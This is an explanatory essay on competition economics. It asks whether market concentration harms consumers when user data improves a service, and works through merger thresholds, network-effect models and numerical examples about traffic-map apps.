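# Does market concentration harm consumers when user data improves a service and creates network effects?

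## The question, the terms and the standard case against concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales or users. Economists usually expect it to hurt consumers, because a firm with few rivals can charge more, let quality slip and put off improvements without losing much business. The effect is less clear when a service improves with use. Search engines, recommendation systems and navigation apps use data from their users to improve, so a service with more users may be better, and dividing the same users among several firms may leave every firm with a worse product. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2023) wrote in *Competition in the Digital Economy* that fewer, larger providers can benefit users where a service gains value with size, but that dominant firms may use their power to raise prices, reduce quality and lower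 output.

A traffic map, for example, collects the position and speed of each phone running it, and its operator turns these reports into travel times for other drivers. Suppose a hundred drivers an hour use a road. A single map would receive all hundred reports, while five maps of equal size would receive twenty each. If the reports scatter independently around the true speed, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so each of the five maps has an error about 2.2 times as large as the single map's. On a motorway with thousands of cars, nobody would notice the difference. On a back road with five drivers an hour, each of the five maps gets only one report, which may be misleading because that driver may have stopped for petrol.

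Are drivers better off with one map app or five? A single app would have better traffic data, but it would have no rival to hold down its subscription price or the number of ads it shows.

### Terms

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The Justice Department's short explainer, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which produce an index of 2,600. Five firms with 20 per cent each produce an index of 2,000. If one of those five had 60 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the index would be 4,000, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. The maximum is 10,000, when a single firm has the whole market.

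Market power is a firm's ability to hold price above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing most of its customers. It often accompanies concentration, but a firm with 80 per cent of drivers has little market power if those drivers would quickly switch to a rival over a difference of one dollar.

Consumer surplus is the most each user would pay for a service minus what they do pay, summed over users. A driver who would pay $9 a month for a map and pays $4 adds $5 a month. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus firms' profits. A price rise that drives nobody away moves money from users to firms, so it lowers consumer surplus and leaves total surplus unchanged. Much of the disagreement about concentration is about whether such a transfer counts as harm.

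A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the classic case, since each new subscriber is another person to call. *Regulating the Feedback Effect* (2020), a chapter in Kevin Werbach's volume *After the Digital Tornado*, distinguishes network effects from scale effects, in which a larger firm has lower costs per unit, and from the feedback effect, in which data from users improves the product. Economists also call this last effect data-enabled learning, and it takes two forms. In across-user learning, one user's data improves the service for others, as when a map app detects a driver moving slowly over a bridge and warns other drivers to avoid it. In within-user learning, a user's data improves the service only for that user, as when the app learns that you leave for work at eight and dislike the ring road.

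Only across-user learning creates a network effect. Within-user learning makes people reluctant to leave, because a new map service would start with no data about them. Most services have both.

### One map, five maps, and who holds the data

The choice between one map and five is really a choice among three arrangements:

- competition with pooled data, where every firm in the market can use all the data;
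- competition with separate data, where data stays with the firm that collected it;
- a single firm that holds all the data.

When one map service replaces five that kept separate data, both the number of sellers and the amount of data behind each product change. If the five had already pooled their data, only the number of sellers changes. People who disagree about whether "competition" is good for a data-driven service often have different starting points in mind, so both sides can be right.

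Pooling data does not solve every problem either. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2023), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, modelled two free platforms that compete for users by choosing learning algorithms. Each algorithm repeatedly recommends an option, records the result and updates its estimates. Users choose a platform at the start and stay with it, and each platform tries to attract as many users as possible. When the market has only one user, competition gives that user the best algorithm available, as in the textbook account.

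When there are many users and services keep their data separate, the quality users receive in equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing their own choice) can fall anywhere between what the best algorithm would give a lone user and what it would give everyone together. Nobody wants to be the first to leave a mediocre algorithm that learns from the whole population, because it can beat an excellent one that learns from a single user. Sharing the data solves this but creates a free-rider problem, since somebody has to try the uncertain options for the group to learn about them and each user would rather leave that to others. Jagadeesan and colleagues constructed cases in which every symmetric equilibrium with shared data falls short of the best achievable quality. Their model has no prices and doesn't let users switch midway, so it cannot be used to rank the three arrangements for a real market.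 It does undercut the assumption that competition alone gives users the best service once they depend on one another's data.

### How price falls as firms are added

The standard case against concentration leaves out data and holds quality fixed. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot first formalized it in 1838. In his model, each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price adjusts so that everything sells.

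Suppose a map subscription costs $2 a month to supply, and Q million people will subscribe at a monthly price of 12 − Q dollars. If a firm has q million subscribers and its rivals have R million combined, the firm's monthly profit is q(12 − q − R − 2) million dollars. For a given R, this profit is greatest at q = (10 − R)/2. When n identical firms all choose q this way, each has 10/(n + 1) million subscribers and the price is 2 + 10/(n + 1) dollars, so each added firm brings the price closer to the $2 cost.

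To win one more subscriber, a firm has to lower the price a little for everybody. A monopolist bears all of the lost revenue, while one of five equal firms bears only a fifth of it and so keeps expanding where a monopolist would have stopped. Perfect competition is the limiting case, with many firms each too small to affect the price, so that price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

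| Equal firms | HHI | Monthly price | Subscribers (millions) | Consumer surplus ($m) | Profits ($m) | Deadweight loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $7.00 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 5,000 | $5.33 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $3.67 | 8.3 | 34.7 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1,111 | $3.00 | 9.0 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect competition | near 0 | $2.00 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

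Deadweight loss is the total surplus that disappears because the price is above cost. At the monopoly price of $7, five million people who would have paid between $2 and $7 for a map go without one, although each would have paid more than it cost to serve them. On a graph of the demand curve, their lost surplus is a triangle five million subscribers wide and $5 high, with an area of $12.5 million a month. Compared with perfect competition, consumers lose $37.5 million a month. Two thirds of that, $25 million, becomes the monopolist's profit, and the rest is the deadweight loss, which nobody receives.

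The deadweight-loss triangle shrinks quickly as firms enter. A second firm removes more than half of it, and with five firms only $1.4 million is left, though consumers would gain another $15 million from perfect competition. This matters if users care about data as well as price, because a market may get most of the efficiency benefit of competition from a handful of firms without splitting its users among dozens.

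Cournot's model is also the theoretical basis for the HHI. In the model, the average gap between price and cost, as a fraction of price and weighted by market share, equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions) divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in sales when price rises by 1 per cent. The formula assumes that firms sell the same product and that its quality doesn't depend on their size. Even for ordinary goods, the link is loose in practice. In *Antitrust and Mergers*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) described the correlation between concentration and price changes as extremely rough, and reported that studies of completed mergers find lower prices nearly as often as higher ones, even in concentrated markets. He cautioned that those findings depend heavily on which mergers a study includes.

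### Quality

Monopolists choose quality as well as price, and Michael Spence (1975) showed that they can choose either too much quality or too little. The price reflects how much the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving, values the product. It doesn't reflect how much quality is worth to the inframarginal buyers, who would stay at a higher price. Let P(x, s) be what the x-th keenest subscriber would pay for a map of quality s. With Q subscribers, a small improvement lets the monopolist collect an extra Q · ∂P(Q, s)/∂s, which is the marginal subscriber's valuation of the improvement multiplied by the number of subscribers. The improvement's value to subscribers is the sum of their own valuations, ∫₀^Q ∂P(x, s)/∂s dx.

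Suppose a map service costs $2 a month per user to supply. Two million commuters would pay up to $10 a month for it, and three million occasional drivers would pay up to $7. The monopolist's most profitable single price is $7. Better traffic forecasts would be worth another $4 a month to each commuter and $1 to each occasional driver. The firm can raise its price by only $1 without losing the occasional drivers, so it would collect an extra $5 million a month, though users value the forecasts at $11 million. If the forecasts cost $8 million a month, the firm won't build them.

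Spoken directions might be worth $2 to each occasional driver and nothing to commuters who know the way. The firm can then charge everybody $9 and collect an extra $10 million, so it spends $8 million on a feature that its users value at $6 million.

A regulator faces the same difficulty, because setting the right quality requires knowing the average valuation over all consumers, which can't be learned from market prices. Spence suggested that capping a firm's rate of return might be attractive where quality varies. Competition can also help, since a second firm could sell the better forecasts to commuters at a higher price. With across-user learning, though, that firm would have only the commuters' data to learn from.

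### Innovation: Arrow and Schumpeter

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to innovate than a newcomer to a competitive industry, because part of what the monopolist gains replaces profit it already had. With the demand curve in the table, an invention that cuts the cost of a subscription from $2 to $1 raises a protected monopolist's profit from $25 million to $30.25 million a month, a gain of $5.25 million. In a competitive market where everyone sells at $2, an inventor with exclusive rights can charge just under $2, serve all ten million subscribers and make about $10 million. The invention would be worth $10.5 million to society if every firm could use it and charge $1, which is twice the monopolist's gain but only slightly more than the competitive inventor's.

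Arrow's comparison assumes that no rival can enter the monopolist's market. If a rival could enter and split the market, the incumbent's profit would fall from $25 million to $11.1 million a month. Keeping the rival out would then be worth $13.9 million a month to the incumbent, while entering would be worth only $11.1 million to the rival. A threatened monopolist may therefore spend more on new technology than its challenger, or buy the challenger.

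Joseph Schumpeter, writing two decades before Arrow, emphasized the advantages of large firms. They can attract talent and pay for research out of profits, and the hope of a temporary monopoly makes the research worthwhile. Schumpeter also saw innovation as the force that topples incumbents. The chapter in Werbach's volume applies this idea to digital markets, citing cases such as Facebook's displacement of MySpace and Google's of Yahoo. It then argues that the feedback effect is stopping innovation from toppling incumbents, because size is no great advantage when improvements come from a newcomer's bright idea, but when they come from machine learning on data about users' choices, the firms with the most users will also be the most innovative. The chapter gives examples such as voice assistants and music recommendations, and concedes that some firms with plenty of data will fail to make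 use of it. The strength of the argument depends on the returns to data, meaning the gain in quality from additional data, which researchers have since measured most thoroughly in web search.

### Williamson's trade-off

Oliver Williamson's *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (1968) provides the classic framework for weighing a benefit of size against the harm of market power. Williamson considered a merger that lowers costs but raises the price. Suppose the map market begins under perfect competition, with a price and unit cost of $2 and ten million subscribers. A merger then raises the price to $3 and lowers the unit cost to $1.80. One million people drop out, and the deadweight loss is ½ × $1 × 1 million, or $0.5 million a month. The firm saves 20 cents on each of the remaining nine million subscriptions, or $1.8 million a month, so total surplus rises by $1.3 million a month.

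Here a 50 per cent price rise makes society as a whole better off because it comes with a 10 per cent cost saving, and a saving of 6 cents would have been enough. On a graph, the deadweight loss is a small triangle that covers only the customers who stop buying, while the saving is a long rectangle that covers everyone who still buys. Williamson conceded that, because such claims are expensive to litigate, courts might reasonably require substantial savings before hearing them.

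In this example, consumers lose $9.5 million a month and the merged firm gains $10.8 million. The merger therefore passes a total surplus test but fails a consumer surplus test.

A quality gain from data can take the place of the cost saving, because surplus depends on the gap between what users would pay and what the service costs. A better map widens that gap just as lower costs do. In the example of one map or five, suppose that a map built on everyone's data is worth $3 a month more to each user than a map built on a fifth of the data, with everything else unchanged.

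| Arrangement | Monthly price | Consumer surplus ($m) | Profits ($m) | Total surplus ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five maps, separate data | $3.67 | 34.7 | 13.9 | 48.6 |
| One map with all the data | $8.50 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 63.4 |
| Five maps, pooled data | $4.17 | 58.7 | 23.5 | 82.2 |

The single map produces more total surplus than five maps with separate data, but less consumer surplus, because the monopolist raises its price by more than the improvement is worth to users. Total surplus is higher with the single map once the data advantage exceeds about $1.39 a month per user. Consumers are better off only if the advantage exceeds $6.67, which is more than half of what the keenest user would have paid for the poorer map. On these assumptions, data can make a single firm better for consumers, but only if the improvement is very large.

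Pooling the data gives the best result by either standard here, but the example's assumptions favor it. The example assumes that sharing costs nothing and that firms collect as much data as they would if they could keep it to themselves. A firm that has to give its reports to four rivals may collect fewer. The pooled outcome also isn't ideal, because even perfect competition supplies too little of a service whose users benefit one another. Finally, the example assumes that every user values the extra data equally, which rules out Spence's problem.

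### Harm when the price is zero

Most drivers pay nothing for their digital maps, so a competition authority that looked only at prices would never find any harm. The Council of Economic Advisers pointed out that advertising and data collection fund such services, so users may be "selling" their data. Users still have a lot at stake, since research cited by the Council estimated that consumers value tools such as search engines and email at thousands of dollars a year.

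When firms charge users nothing and can't easily pay them, they have to compete in other ways, most directly on quality. A map provider without rivals can update its roads less often, or steer drivers past businesses that pay for the traffic. A competition authority can adapt the ordinary test for market power and ask whether a firm could profitably make its service slightly but noticeably worse. This test is hard to apply in practice because quality has many dimensions and, unlike price, isn't recorded on invoices.

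Advertising works more like a price. If the ads on a map annoy a user as much as a $7 monthly fee would, the user is as badly off as a subscriber who pays $7. But the firm would receive the full $7 from the fee, while the ads may bring in only $4. In that case, $3 is lost on every user who stays, in addition to the usual deadweight loss from those who leave. Concentration among maps can also raise the price that advertisers pay.

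Privacy is the most difficult of the three, because collecting the data that improves a service may also intrude on users. A user's location history, for example, improves traffic forecasts but also shows where the user sleeps. The Council noted that firms can use what they learn to improve their products, which benefits users, or to personalise prices, which may benefit firms at users' expense. A rise in data collection after a merger therefore proves little by itself, but it is evidence of market power if users object to the collection and would have switched to a rival that collected less.

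### When American regulators presume harm

In December 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly issued merger guidelines that set out when they presume a merger illegal because of concentration. Under *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. They also presume it illegal if the merged firm has more than 30 per cent of the market and the index rises by more than 100 points. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, so a firm with 20 per cent of the market that buys one with 5 per cent adds 200 points.

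If two of the five equal maps merged, the index would rise from 2,000 to 2,800, well above the threshold. A merger between two of six equal maps would raise it from 1,667 to 2,222, which also triggers the presumption today but would not have under the 2010 guidelines. Those guidelines required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 thresholds return to levels the agencies first adopted in 1982.

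The 2023 guidelines remained in effect after the administration that wrote them left office, as Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced in February 2025. Hovenkamp was still treating them as the government's policy in August 2026. The Justice Department's *2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023) page describes them as non-binding, and the merging firms can rebut the presumption. The Congressional Research Service considered it an open question whether courts would follow the agencies in treating market structure as important in its own right.

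Merging firms can rebut the government's case by showing efficiencies, meaning lower costs or better products. As Hovenkamp explains the guidelines, the government first has to show that a merger threatens competition. If the evidence points to a 3 per cent price rise, the firms must then prove savings big enough to reverse all of it, so that consumers are unharmed, which is close to a consumer-surplus standard. In the maps example, five firms merging into one would have to show a data advantage of $6.67 per user, and Williamson's $1.39 would not be enough. American courts accept that better products count in a merger's favour. Hovenkamp cites the Supreme Court's *Brunswick* decision, which rejected a complaint against a company that had bought struggling bowling alleys and invested in them.

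European policy is moving towards giving such arguments more weight. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May said the European Commission's draft merger guidelines make efficiencies central to the assessment. The Commission was due to finish the reform by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

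All these thresholds apply to mergers. If a mapping service reaches 90 per cent of drivers without a merger, because each new driver improves it for the next, the presumption does not apply.

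## 1974 to 1998: why perfect competition supplies too little

Long before traffic apps existed, economists studied how one person's decision to join a telephone network affects its other users. A new subscriber, like a new driver on a traffic map, pays for the service but isn't paid for improving it.

### A service nobody wants to join first

When a telephone company launches a video calling service, its first customers have nobody to call. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, analyzed this problem in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974). He looked for groups of subscribers that could last because, at the current price, every member wants to stay and nobody outside wants to join. Several such groups can be possible at the same price. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011), an introduction to a reprint of the paper, gives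 the example of two pairs of people who each want to call only their partner. If the price is low enough, the service can end up with no subscribers, either pair, or all four people.

In the simplest version of the model, people care how many others subscribe but not who they are. Let f be the fraction of the population that subscribes, and let each person value the service at w × f dollars, where w is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population. People with the highest w subscribe first, so the last subscriber has w = 100(1 − f) and will pay at most 100f(1 − f) dollars. Plotted against f, this maximum price gives a demand curve shaped like an upside-down U. It starts at zero because a service without subscribers is worthless, peaks at $25 when half the population has joined, and falls back to zero as the service reaches people who hardly want it.

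At a price of $16, the curve allows a network of 20 per cent or 80 per cent of the population, and an empty network is always possible too. The 20 per cent network is unstable. If membership slips to 15 per cent, the least keen subscriber values the service at only $12.75 and leaves. That makes the service less valuable to the rest, who keep leaving until the network is empty. If membership reaches 25 per cent, the least keen subscriber values the service at $18.75, so more people join until the network reaches 80 per cent. Rohlfs called this threshold, here 20 per cent, the critical mass.

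If the price is above $25, nobody subscribes. Yet Schmalensee pointed out that three quarters of the population would pay more than $25 if everybody belonged. Suppose the service costs $30 per person to supply. No seller charging a single price can cover that cost, so the market supplies nothing. If everyone were connected, the service would be worth $50 to the average person, $20 more than it costs.

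Rohlfs proposed two ways to get past the critical mass. A provider could give the service away to a well-chosen group for a while, or start with a low price and raise it as membership grows. If the giveaway is too small, members leave once it ends, and all the money spent on it is wasted. Starting can be easier in real populations because people mostly call a few contacts, and two friends can agree to subscribe together. Schmalensee noted that Facebook's launch through universities, where students mainly wanted to reach one another, closely fit Rohlfs's discussion.

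### How to draw the demand curve

People often have to decide whether to buy before they know how many others will. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, assumed that buyers form expectations about the size of the network and that those expectations prove correct. In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the buyer's own taste for the product, y is the number of people the buyer expects on the same network, and v(y) is the value of a network of that size. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, also required expectations to be correct, and used this to construct what they called the fulfilled-expectations demand curve, p(n, n).

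1. Fix an expectation, nᵉ, about the size of the network. Let p(n, nᵉ) be the most that the n-th keenest person would pay, given that expectation. For a fixed nᵉ this is an ordinary demand curve, which slopes down because later buyers are less keen.
2. Raise the expectation. Everyone will now pay more, so the whole curve shifts up.
3. On each curve, find the point where n equals nᵉ. At any other point people have guessed wrong about the size of the network.
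4. Join up these points. The result is p(n, n), the price at which n people buy when all of them correctly expect n buyers.

In the video calling example, p(n, nᵉ) = 100nᵉ(1 − n), where n is a fraction of the population. If people expect 20 per cent to join, the curve is a straight line that starts at $20 and falls to $16 at n = 0.2. If they expect half to join, it starts at $50 and falls to $25 at n = 0.5. If they expect 80 per cent, it starts at $80 and falls to $16 at n = 0.8. These three points lie on the upside-down U.

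Two forces therefore act on the curve as the network grows. The next buyer is less keen, which pulls the price down, and the network is more useful, which pushes it up. If the network benefit is weak, p(n, n) slopes down everywhere and looks like any other demand curve. If it is strong, the curve rises before it falls. Economides and Himmelberg showed that it rises at first if any one of three conditions holds:

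- the product is useless to a lone user, like a telephone;
- the first few users add a great deal, as in an online discussion group on an obscure subject;
- many keen buyers are on the verge of joining even an empty network, which they thought might describe popular word processors.

Economides and Himmelberg used "critical mass" for the smallest network that can exist in equilibrium at any price, which is the size at the peak of the curve. In the video calling example, that is half the population, whereas Rohlfs's critical mass was 20 per cent at a price of $16. They assumed that when several sizes are possible, people coordinate on the largest, so the network jumps from nothing to half the population as the cost of the service falls past $25. A map app may have no critical mass, since a map without live traffic data still shows the roads.

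### The benefit that no buyer counts

Under perfect competition the price equals marginal cost, c, so the network grows until p(n, n) = c. For an ordinary product that size is efficient, because the last buyer values the product at exactly what it costs to make.

A network is different. The total value of a network of size n is the sum of what all its members would pay, ∫₀ⁿ p(q, n) dq. When the network grows slightly, this total changes by

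p(n, n) + ∫₀ⁿ p₂(q, n) dq,

where p₂ is the increase in a person's willingness to pay when the network gets bigger. The newcomer's own valuation is p(n, n). The integral is the gain to everybody already on the network, and it plays no part in the newcomer's decision. A person who values the service at $65 won't pay $70 for it, even if joining would be worth $10 to the other users combined.

A small firm has no reason to make up the difference either. If it pays someone to join, nearly all the improvement goes to its rivals' customers, because all the firms share one network. Perfect competition therefore produces a network that is too small, and at some costs, as in the $30 video service, it produces no network when there should be one. Rohlfs concluded in the opening pages of the 1974 paper that a price below the cost of connecting a subscriber, "perhaps much lower", might be justified.

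### A monopolist owns the benefit and still supplies less

A monopolist seems well placed to correct this undersupply. Because it owns the whole network, it can charge other users more when a new user improves the service for them. It can also persuade people that the network will be large, which no small competitor can do.

Economides and Himmelberg found that a monopolist that charges everyone the same price nevertheless builds a smaller network than perfect competition does. Its profit is n(p(n, n) − c), and it stops expanding when

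p(n, n) + n · dp(n, n)/dn = c.

The monopolist stays in business only if its price is above c. The equation then requires dp(n, n)/dn to be negative, so the firm must be on the falling part of the curve, at a point higher than c. It never stops on the rising part, because adding users there lets it raise its price. Past the peak, every expansion requires a lower price for all its customers, even after allowing for the improvement in the network, so the monopolist stops expanding before the price falls to c. Perfect competition continues down the curve to c and so reaches more people. If a few firms share one network, the number of users falls between the two. The paper concluded that network effects are no argument for monopoly.

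A monopolist may do even worse if it can't commit to a large network. In Katz and Shapiro's main model, buyers foresee that a monopolist will charge a high price and have few customers, so they are willing to pay less for its product. It can earn less profit than it would as one of two firms, because a rival's presence convinces buyers that the product will be widely used.

The case against monopoly assumes that the monopolist charges everyone the same price and that competitors share one network. For services that learn from their users, sharing a network means that competitors pool their user data.

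### Fax machines

The American fax market suited the theory well, because machines built to one industry standard could all reach one another. Economides and Himmelberg reported that the average machine cost more than $2,000 in the early 1980s, about $500 by 1985 and about $250 by 1987. Unit sales more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988, after most of the fall in price.

Part of the delay came from buyers waiting for a better price. In the model, the yearly cost of owning a machine now instead of later is ρp − p′, where ρ is the interest rate, p is the price and p′ is the yearly change in price. At the assumed interest rate of 20 per cent, a $500 machine whose price is falling by $150 a year costs its owner $250 a year. If the price is instead steady at $250, the yearly cost is $50, so buyers have four fifths less reason to wait even though the price has only halved.

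The authors attributed most of the remaining surge to the network. They took fax prices and sales from 1979 to 1992, used survey data on incomes to estimate how many people would want a machine at each price, and assumed that a machine's value is proportional to nᵅ, where n is the number already installed. Then they found the α that best fitted the growth in sales. Their theory had assumed an α between 0 and 1, so that each extra machine adds less value than the one before, but the estimates were between 3.6 and 6.2. At 3.6, doubling the number of machines makes each one about twelve times as valuable, which is hard to believe when each one can reach only twice as many people.

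Economides and Himmelberg also found this troubling. When they treated prices differently, α fell to 2.5, which still makes each machine nearly six times as valuable when the number of machines doubles. They had at most fifteen yearly observations and warned that their margins of error were "grossly misleading" for so small a sample. Their study makes it plausible that fax machines spread faster because other people had them, but its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable. It also cannot test the ranking of monopoly and competition, because it follows a single market.

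### Separate networks and the exception for monopoly

Katz and Shapiro studied firms that can choose whether to make their products compatible. Compatible products form one network, so each customer adds value for every firm's customers, rather than only for customers of the same firm. Total sales are highest when all products are compatible, and as the number of compatible firms grows, the market approaches perfect competition.

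When products are incompatible, firms with identical costs and products may split the market equally, or one may take all of it, because buyers will pay more for whichever product they expect to be popular. Schmalensee cautioned that these expectations matter most for purchases that commit buyers to one product, such as a video recorder that plays only one kind of tape. People can easily drop an internet service or use several at once (multi-homing), so guessing wrong about which one will become popular harms them less.

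Firms often have too little reason to become compatible, since part of the gain goes to consumers. The largest firm may refuse because compatibility would give smaller rivals access to its network. Small firms can also be too keen on compatibility. A firm that builds an adapter to connect to a bigger network may profit mainly by taking customers from its owner, which is no gain to society. Disputes over whether to make dominant firms share data with rivals involve the same conflict of interests. Katz and Shapiro also warned that nobody may want to pay to build a network if anyone can connect to it for free, and this applies to data as well.

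Economides and Flyer (1997), in *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods*, found a case in which monopoly gives the highest total surplus. They studied a product that costs nothing to supply and is useless on its own. Its value to each person is that person's taste multiplied by the size of the network, as in the video calling example, but with tastes and population both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under monopoly, two thirds of the population joins. When a second, incompatible firm enters, the leader keeps 64 per cent of the population and the newcomer gets 24 per cent, charging about a sixth of the leader's price. Further entrants get very small shares.

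| Firms | Total surplus | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| Two, incompatible | 0.290 | 0.173 |
| Very many, incompatible | 0.289 | 0.175 |
| Two, compatible | 0.352 | 0.211 |
| Very many, compatible | 0.500 | 0.500 |

(The rows for compatible firms come from solving the model's equations.)

Entry by incompatible firms lowers total surplus because it draws some users onto small, nearly useless networks. But the loss is under 3 per cent, while consumer surplus rises by 18 per cent as the leader cuts its price. Economides and Flyer wrote that consumer surplus also falls, but their own figures show it rising. *Competition Policy In Network Industries* (Economides, 2004) gives the consumer figures and correctly concludes that monopoly produces the highest total surplus and the lowest consumer surplus. An authority that protects consumers would therefore still want a second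 firm to enter.

Compatibility does better than monopoly on both measures, but the leading firm won't choose it when incompatibility is more profitable. In the model, the leader earns 0.110 if the two firms are incompatible, while each firm earns 0.070 if they are compatible. The leader agrees to compatibility only if the product has enough value on its own, because a network advantage is then worth less to the firm.

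Even with free entry, no fixed costs and no misconduct, the HHI in this model never falls below about 4,600, well above the 1,800 at which American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. Economides concluded that a high HHI in such a market is weak evidence that a firm has done anything wrong. It may still be evidence that consumers are paying too much, since they would be better off if the products were compatible.

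The product in this model is an extreme case. It has no value without other users, and the ten-millionth user adds as much as the tenth. A service that improves with user data usually works to some degree without it, and usually improves less with each addition of data.

### One hundred users: an illustrative example

The next example puts pooled data, separate data and a single firm side by side. The numbers are invented. There are 100 potential users of a service that costs 70 per user to supply. Each has a taste for it, and tastes run evenly from 0 to 100. A user will pay

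taste + b × (number of users in the same data pool),

so b is the value to each user of one more person's data. This is Katz and Shapiro's formula with a straight line for v. Let b be 0.25.

If n people use the service and all the data is in one pool, the least keen user has a taste of 100 − n and will pay up to 100 − n + 0.25n. The fulfilled-expectations demand curve is therefore p(n, n) = 100 − 0.75n. The curve slopes down everywhere, so this service has no critical mass.

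**Competition with pooled data.** The price is 70, and solving 100 − 0.75n = 70 gives 40 users. The last user has a taste of 60 and gets 10 from the others' data, so they break even. Surplus rises by 1 with each keener user, so total consumer surplus is ½ × 40², or 800.

One more user would add 0.25 to the value each of the 40 existing users gets, or 10 in all. Somebody with a taste of 55 values the service at 65 and doesn't join, although joining would create 75 of value (65 for the new user and 10 for the existing ones) at a cost of 70. With n users, total surplus is 30n − 0.25n², which is greatest at 60 users.

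**A single firm with all the data** maximizes n(30 − 0.75n) by serving 20 users at a price of 85. Its profit is 300 and consumer surplus is 200. If it couldn't convince people in advance that it would have 20 users, it would serve only about 17.

If there are very many tiny firms with separate data, each firm's data is negligible, so only the 30 people with tastes above 70 buy. Consumer surplus is 450.

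| Arrangement | Users | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 60 | 55 | 1,800 | −900 | 900 |
| Competition, pooled data | 40 | 70 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Two firms, separate data | 24 | 79 | 288 | 216 | 504 |
| One firm, all the data | 20 | 85 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Very many firms, separate data | 30 | 70 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

Total surplus is higher under the monopolist than in the fragmented market, but consumers are less than half as well off. The monopolist's data is worth 5 to each user, and it charges 15 more than the tiny firms do.

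The comparison depends on b. The monopolist serves 15/(1 − b) users and charges 85 at any value of b, because it responds to better data by adding users rather than raising its price. Its profit plus consumer surplus is 225/(1 − b) + 112.5/(1 − b)², which exceeds the fragmented market's 450 once b is above about 0.19, where the data adds only about 3.5 to each user's valuation.

Consumers prefer the monopolist only if its data is worth more to each user than the extra 15 it charges, which requires b to exceed 0.5. Above that value, a newcomer with no data couldn't win a single user even by selling at cost, so data valuable enough to make the monopolist better for consumers also protects it from entry.

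Consumers are better off under pooled competition than under monopoly at every b. Up to b = 0.7, the point at which pooled competition serves everybody, it serves twice as many people as monopoly and produces four times the consumer surplus. It also produces more total surplus until b reaches 0.85. At that point the monopolist serves everybody too, so total surplus is the same and the two differ only in how that surplus is divided between consumers and the firm.

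The fragmented market is a weak comparison for the monopoly, because nothing in the example explains why users would stay scattered among tiny firms when each would gain by moving to a larger one at the same price. The row for two firms makes a fairer comparison. Each firm chooses how many users to serve, taking the other's number as given, and users foresee how good each service will be. Compared with the monopolist, two firms with separate data produce slightly more total surplus and leave consumers 44 per cent better off. A regulator's view of the monopoly may therefore depend on whether the alternative is hundreds of firms or two.

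### Diminishing returns, price discrimination and subsidies

The example assumes that the hundredth user's data is worth as much as the first's. Katz and Shapiro assumed instead that v flattens out as the network grows, which fits traffic reports better. Suppose the first ten users' data adds 5 to everyone's valuation and further data adds nothing. Pooled competition then serves 35 people, which is also the optimum, because the thirty-fifth user's data adds nothing. Three firms with separate data and more than ten users each would offer the same quality as a monopolist. Both the under-provision and the case for a single firm depend on the value of the last user's data, not the total value of the data.

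Price discrimination, meaning different prices for different users, can lead a monopolist to serve more people. If it could charge each user the full value they placed on the service, it would serve the optimal 60 people, because it would collect the entire surplus of 900 and leave consumers none. Economides's survey *The Economics of Networks* noted that such perfect discrimination is usually not feasible.

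Cruder forms of price discrimination are common. Suppose that, with b back at 0.25, the monopolist can tell its keener users from the rest. It charges the 15 keenest users 92.50 and the next 15 users 77.50. Profit rises from 300 to 450, and consumer surplus also rises, from 200 to 225, because the ten extra users improve the service for everybody. Without the data effect (b = 0), the same kind of split would reduce consumer surplus from 112.5 to 100. Economides and Himmelberg acknowledged that their result against monopoly might not hold under more elaborate pricing.

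A firm can also give discounts to the users who contribute most. Economides relayed an anecdote about Cantor Fitzgerald, which had 70 per cent of the secondary market in 30-year US government bonds. The broker reportedly offered Salomon, the largest trader, prices between a tenth and a fifth of what small traders paid, because Salomon's orders made the market more attractive to other traders. A data-driven service could similarly give discounts to people who drive on roads that nobody else reports on.

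A subsidy corrects the under-provision directly and leaves competition in place. In the example, a subsidy of 15 per user lowers the price under pooled competition from 70 to 55 and brings in the optimal 60 users. Economides, in a chapter of *The New Economy and Beyond*, edited by Dennis Jansen, argued that a subsidy is often enough and that regulating every industry with network effects would be foolish. But in the example, the government would spend 900 to raise total surplus by 100, so the subsidy would not be worthwhile if each unit of tax revenue did more than about 0.11 of damage elsewhere in the economy. A discount only for the 20 people who would otherwise stay out would cost 300, if the government could identify them.

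## 1981 to 2022: firms that learn from customers, and when a lead becomes permanent

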